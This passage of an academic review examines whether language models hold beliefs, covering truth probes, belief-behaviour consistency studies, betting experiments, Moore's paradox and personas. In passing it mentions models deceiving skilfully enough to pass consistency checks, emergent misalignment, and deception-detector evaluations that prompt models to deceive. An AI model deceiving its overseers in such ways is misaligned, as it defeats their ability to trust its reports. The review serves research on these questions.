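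| False answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning the false answer had much less effect than asserting it, so the measure isn't just detecting which words are in the prompt. The dominant answer was usually also the one the model gave. To test whether dominance influences the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a vector containing the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model didn't necessarily change its answer in these cases.

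The researchers also tested whether models could report these states. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in the model's activity, and asked it to label others without telling it what the numbers meant. On factual questions the models were right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers added a vector for the false answer and left the text unchanged, Gemma gave that answer the top label 47% of the time, up from 17%. Llama was close to chance on a second task, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to.

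A model can represent Nissan without believing that Nissan made the car. The concept might be prominent because the model is considering it or is about to write it. The effect of the instructions suggests something like this. An instruction to trust the user gives no evidence about who made a car, yet in both models the choice of instruction made a bigger difference than the reliability of the source (0.48 versus 0.18 in Gemma, and 0.14 versus 0.07 in Llama).

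### Is inner evidence enough?

Friedman and Duede argue that findings of this kind can't establish that a model has beliefs unless researchers also study its behaviour in many different settings. Among other things, they worry that a probe finds the concept its designers trained it to find. Researchers who studied Othello-GPT, a model trained on board-game moves, got very different results when they probed for "my" and "your" squares instead of black and white ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's example of common opinion shows that a truth probe has the same weakness.

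Their main worry is about a state philosophers call acceptance. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled in court, and plan everything she says around it, while privately doubting it. Michael Bratman distinguished acceptance from belief. A belief stays the same from one setting to another and responds to evidence, while what someone accepts can change with what is at stake. An acceptance could still meet many of the requirements for a belief, because it can influence what a system writes, appear across many topics and be fairly coherent. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see whether the state changes.

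This objection applies to probes that only sort plain statements into true and false. For example, a probe classified many claims implanted through a system prompt as true, although the model gave them up when challenged. Mendozza and Søgaard's findings on accuracy and uniformity show that a direction follows truth across subjects, but they can't rule out acceptance either.

The objection is less convincing as a general doubt about internal evidence. Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how probing could detect a difference as fine as the one between belief and acceptance, but researchers can measure a model's internal state while varying the setting. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did roughly this and found that the instructions had a strong effect, which looks more like acceptance than belief. Friedman and Duede would probably welcome such experiments, since they want to combine internal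 tools with behavioural tests.

Behavioural tests can also miss information inside a model. Someone who saw only UnifiedQA's replies to the misleading prompts might have concluded that the model had lost information that CCS could still extract from its internal activity.

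## Does treating models as believers predict what they do, and whose beliefs would they be?

Researchers use truth probes to look for beliefs inside a network. They can also test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, without examining its internals. For interpretationists, passing such a test is most of what it takes to have beliefs, but the result also matters to anyone who relies on a model's decisions.

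### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three subjects. In one, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from details such as age, weight and medical history. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, social science, it read about a survey experiment and predicted which of two groups would give the higher average answer.

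The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The model had to answer one with a number, one with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing from five ranges. The other 13 questions asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of them included a rule for deciding.

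The rules took three forms that call for the same choice. Suppose p is the probability that the patient has the disease, and a bet wins r points if she does and loses 1 point if she doesn't. On average the bet gains

p × r − (1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Now suppose that missing a case costs r times as much as an unnecessary screening. Leaving the patient unscreened then has an expected cost of p × r, and screening her has an expected cost of 1 − p, so screening is cheaper above the same value of p. The researchers could also just tell the model to screen anyone whose probability is at least 1/(r + 1). They used four values of r.

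| r | Screen if the probability is at least | Bet | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 2 unnecessary screenings |
| 4 | 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 unnecessary screenings |
| 9 | 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 unnecessary screenings |
| 19 | 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 unnecessary screenings |

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers about a case depend on a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision,

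logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

α and β differ between questions, but β is always positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. When the model states a probability, the formula treats that number as varying randomly around z.

In an invented example, α is 2.8 and β is 2 for one of the screening questions. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 0.20. It recommends screening 75% of the time when z is 0.3 and 17% of the time when z is 0.1. If α were 0.7 and β were 0.5, the switching point would be the same, but it would recommend screening 57% of the time when z is 0.3 and 40% when z is 0.1, so knowing the belief would hardly help predict the decision.

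The test is informative only if the formula is this simple. A flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in one number, and that number would no longer behave like a belief. Wilder makes the same point about beliefs in general in a blog post, arguing that we can explain any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and desires, so we have to start from some idea of what a reasonable agent would believe and do.

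### What the number predicts

The researchers fitted the formula on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each new case, they worked out z from the model's answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about probability from the decisions.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, gave almost identical results.

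A harder test left one form of rule or one subject out of the fitting. For the most capable models, the formula still accurately predicted decisions for the one left out. Someone who knew how such a model decides about kidney patients could therefore predict how it would decide about werewolves.

For the best models, one stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together, achieving over 90% of their improvement over guessing. As an invented example, suppose guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, the other answers give 0.90, and the stated probability alone gives 0.87. The stated probability then achieves 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement, or about 93%. Weaker models' stated probabilities were a much poorer guide.

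Many weaker models also needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about screening. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined closely, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions and showed hardly any of this difference. Smolin and Wilder don't call the difference irrational, since a cautious person might also turn down a bet that is favourable on average. They conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

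These results are good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do. But every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a model could have written down an estimate, compared it with the threshold and chosen accordingly. The belief that guided the decision might then have existed only in the text of that reply. The questions were also about cases described in the prompt, so they test whether a model forms a steady judgement from what it has just read, not whether it holds a standing belief, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

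A hospital's risk calculator would also do well on the kidney cases. It turns a patient's age and test results into one number, and a program could apply any of the rules to that number without mistakes, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could answer that the calculator does one narrow job, whereas the same language model also judges werewolves and surveys. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the findings are evidence of belief.

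### Betting against oneself

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, they asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them prediction market odds and 100 dollars to bet, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time.

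The models bet consistently rather than at random, but their bets didn't match their stated confidence. The direction of the bets hardly changed when the researchers changed how much the models should value larger winnings.

A market price is evidence, so seeing the odds might have changed a model's estimate. But that should make its bets smaller, not reverse them. If a model gives an event 70% and the market gives it 40%, averaging the two gives 55%, which is still high enough to justify betting on the event at the market price.

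Confusing the likelier outcome with the better bet would explain more of the mistakes. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 90%, the better bet is against the event, because the price of betting on it is too high. A model that backed the likelier outcome would bet on the event. Pal and colleagues first checked that models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and most could. But that check couldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

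They also asked trivia questions and offered the models a search tool that always gave the right answer, to use only when unsure. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. Most models did this to some extent, but far from perfectly, and for a few combinations of model and confidence measure the link between confidence and searching was close to zero. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models mostly failed to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, even though it was often informative. They kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty.

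Pal and colleagues found that well-calibrated models, those that are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% confident, were not much more likely to act on their confidence. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes acted less consistently than much smaller models. These results don't fit well with the steady improvement that Smolin and Wilder found, but the models tested are older and the tasks differ. One of the confidence measures Pal and colleagues used also required a bare "T" or "F", which left the model no room to reason.

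Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations and think both are partly right. The stated number may be a poor measure of the confidence that guides the model, or the model may have no fixed confidence.

### Knowing more than the number says

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out the conditions a model's stated probabilities must meet to count as the beliefs behind its decisions. A stated probability should reflect everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the patients it diagnoses actually have the disease more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the 30% leaves out.

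As the number rises, the model should also shift towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model's answers meet both conditions, some roughly rational agent who held the stated beliefs could have acted in the same way. The proof doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. It also doesn't show that the model really holds the beliefs, and a model that deceived skilfully enough could meet both conditions.

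The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, running GPT-5 at both low and high reasoning, which made 16 combinations of model and task. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% for Llama and by 5–6% for the others. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at low reasoning, the improvement could have been due to chance. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one, Llama on childhood fever, failed.

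Yamin and colleagues say that a rational agent that fails the first condition must "know more than they say". But a model can fail without holding anything back, because its answers vary between conversations and the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate ones. If its estimate for a patient varies around 0.3, it might write 0.2 in one conversation and act on 0.4 in another. The decision then adds information because it is a second reading of the same uncertain estimate.

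Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. They repeated the first test using the hidden number inferred from all 16 answers instead of a single stated number. For highly capable models, the decisions then added very little information about the truth, less than 5% by their measure. The models and tasks were different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Choosing for one reason and giving another

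A model can also act consistently and be wrong about why. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better in some respect. The model also said which quality mattered most to its choice.

The researchers used the choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each quality. If d is how many levels option A is above option B on a quality, and w is the weight of that quality, then

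logit(probability of choosing A) = constant + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Suppose drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, one level worse on durability and equal on adherence. With invented weights of 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and no constant, the sum is 1.0 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 25% that the model chooses A. The formula therefore predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

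On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The quality the model named matched the main reason identified by the formula only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this superficial belief, meaning that the models act as if guided by stable priorities but can only partly report them.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its main reason supports the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name that reason. If the model never named it in those cases, its reason would match the formula's in about 76% of the cases the formula predicted correctly (0.610/0.804). The formula also only estimates what drove the choice. But the models' reasons were not arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant,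 such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it at most 0.3% of the time.

### Asserting what one doesn't believe

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation for the absurdity is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. A model that gives a 90% chance of rain and then bets on a dry day presents a similar problem, because its bet conflicts with the belief its forecast implied.

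In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand this link between asserting and believing. They gave the models sentences spoken by a character called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what she said made sense. They didn't ask the models about their own beliefs.

The models mostly judged these sentences as people do, as less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than a flat contradiction. Changing the wording made little difference, but the models accepted the sentence much more often when the situation changed so that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. They were right to, because she wasn't vouching for the first half. With reasoning, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary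 sentence in the same setting.

The researchers then asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in a given situation, and which situation she was probably in, given what she had said. The answers to the two questions should be consistent. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, and not to say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." But when they were told that she had said this second sentence, they often decided that she was probably in that situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common.

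The written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. Here, recall produces answers that look like an understanding of belief. This doesn't show whether a model means its own statements, and larger models might do better.

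### Weights, conversation or persona

All these tests assume one believer whose words and actions should fit together. Smolin and Wilder asked for each answer separately, so the believer they were testing was whatever those separate replies had in common. According to Wilder, the believer could be the trained model itself, the model with a particular set of instructions, the model with everything written so far in a conversation, or a persona, which is a character the model takes on. Smolin and Wilder cite the philosophers David Chalmers, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin among those who have discussed these options.

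They tested part of this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had the model reason five times about each of 30 cases in a subject, for example about how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without asking it for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, now asking for a probability. If the belief belonged only to the weights, the probability shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

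About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences in the reasoning it was continuing. The rest was variation among answers that continued the same reasoning. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same reasoning than from probabilities stated after different reasoning about the same case.

The figure covers only differences between the model's answers about the same case, not differences from one patient to another, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's beliefs belong to the conversation. Answers given after different reasoning still helped to predict the model's decisions, so conversations with the same model had something in common. A person who thought through the same patient's file on two mornings might also reach slightly different conclusions. But on the second morning she would remember the first, whereas two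 conversations can run at the same time without either affecting the other.

The best candidate for the believer may therefore depend on the belief. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in almost every conversation, and acts accordingly, it is simplest to say that the trained model believes it. If one copy of the model concludes from a transcript that Jamie is a werewolf, and another copy concludes that Jamie is innocent, each belief belongs to a conversation rather than to the trained model.

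Beliefs are harder to attribute when a model adopts a persona. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, using the example of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions, and then reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. The character it plays claims to have had one object in mind from the start, as a human player would, but the model had no such belief to reveal.

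Wilder describes two ways to think about a model whose personas disagree. The model may be a platform that can run many agents, each with its own beliefs, or a single agent that plays roles as an actor does while keeping its own beliefs. Conflicts between personas could reveal incoherence in a single agent, but on a platform they are no more surprising than disagreements between two people. He also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one way makes it behave badly in others. The new habits go together much as they would in a person with a bad character, but people don't switch between personas as models do.

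Whether we can call a model dishonest depends partly on whose beliefs it expresses, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models rarely deceive in their usual role as helpful assistants, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage it. A false statement in such a situation may be only part of the role, and it would be honest if the instructions had changed what the model believes.

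Smolin and Wilder's method could help here, although they didn't apply it to personas. Researchers could give a model the same kidney patients in a cautious persona and a reckless one, then work out the hidden number for each persona. If the numbers agreed and only the thresholds for screening differed, the personas would share a belief about the patient but differ in how much risk they accept. If the numbers differed, either each persona would have its own view of the patient, or the model would be giving the answers it expects such a character to give. The method can't distinguish these two possibilities because it uses only what the model writes.
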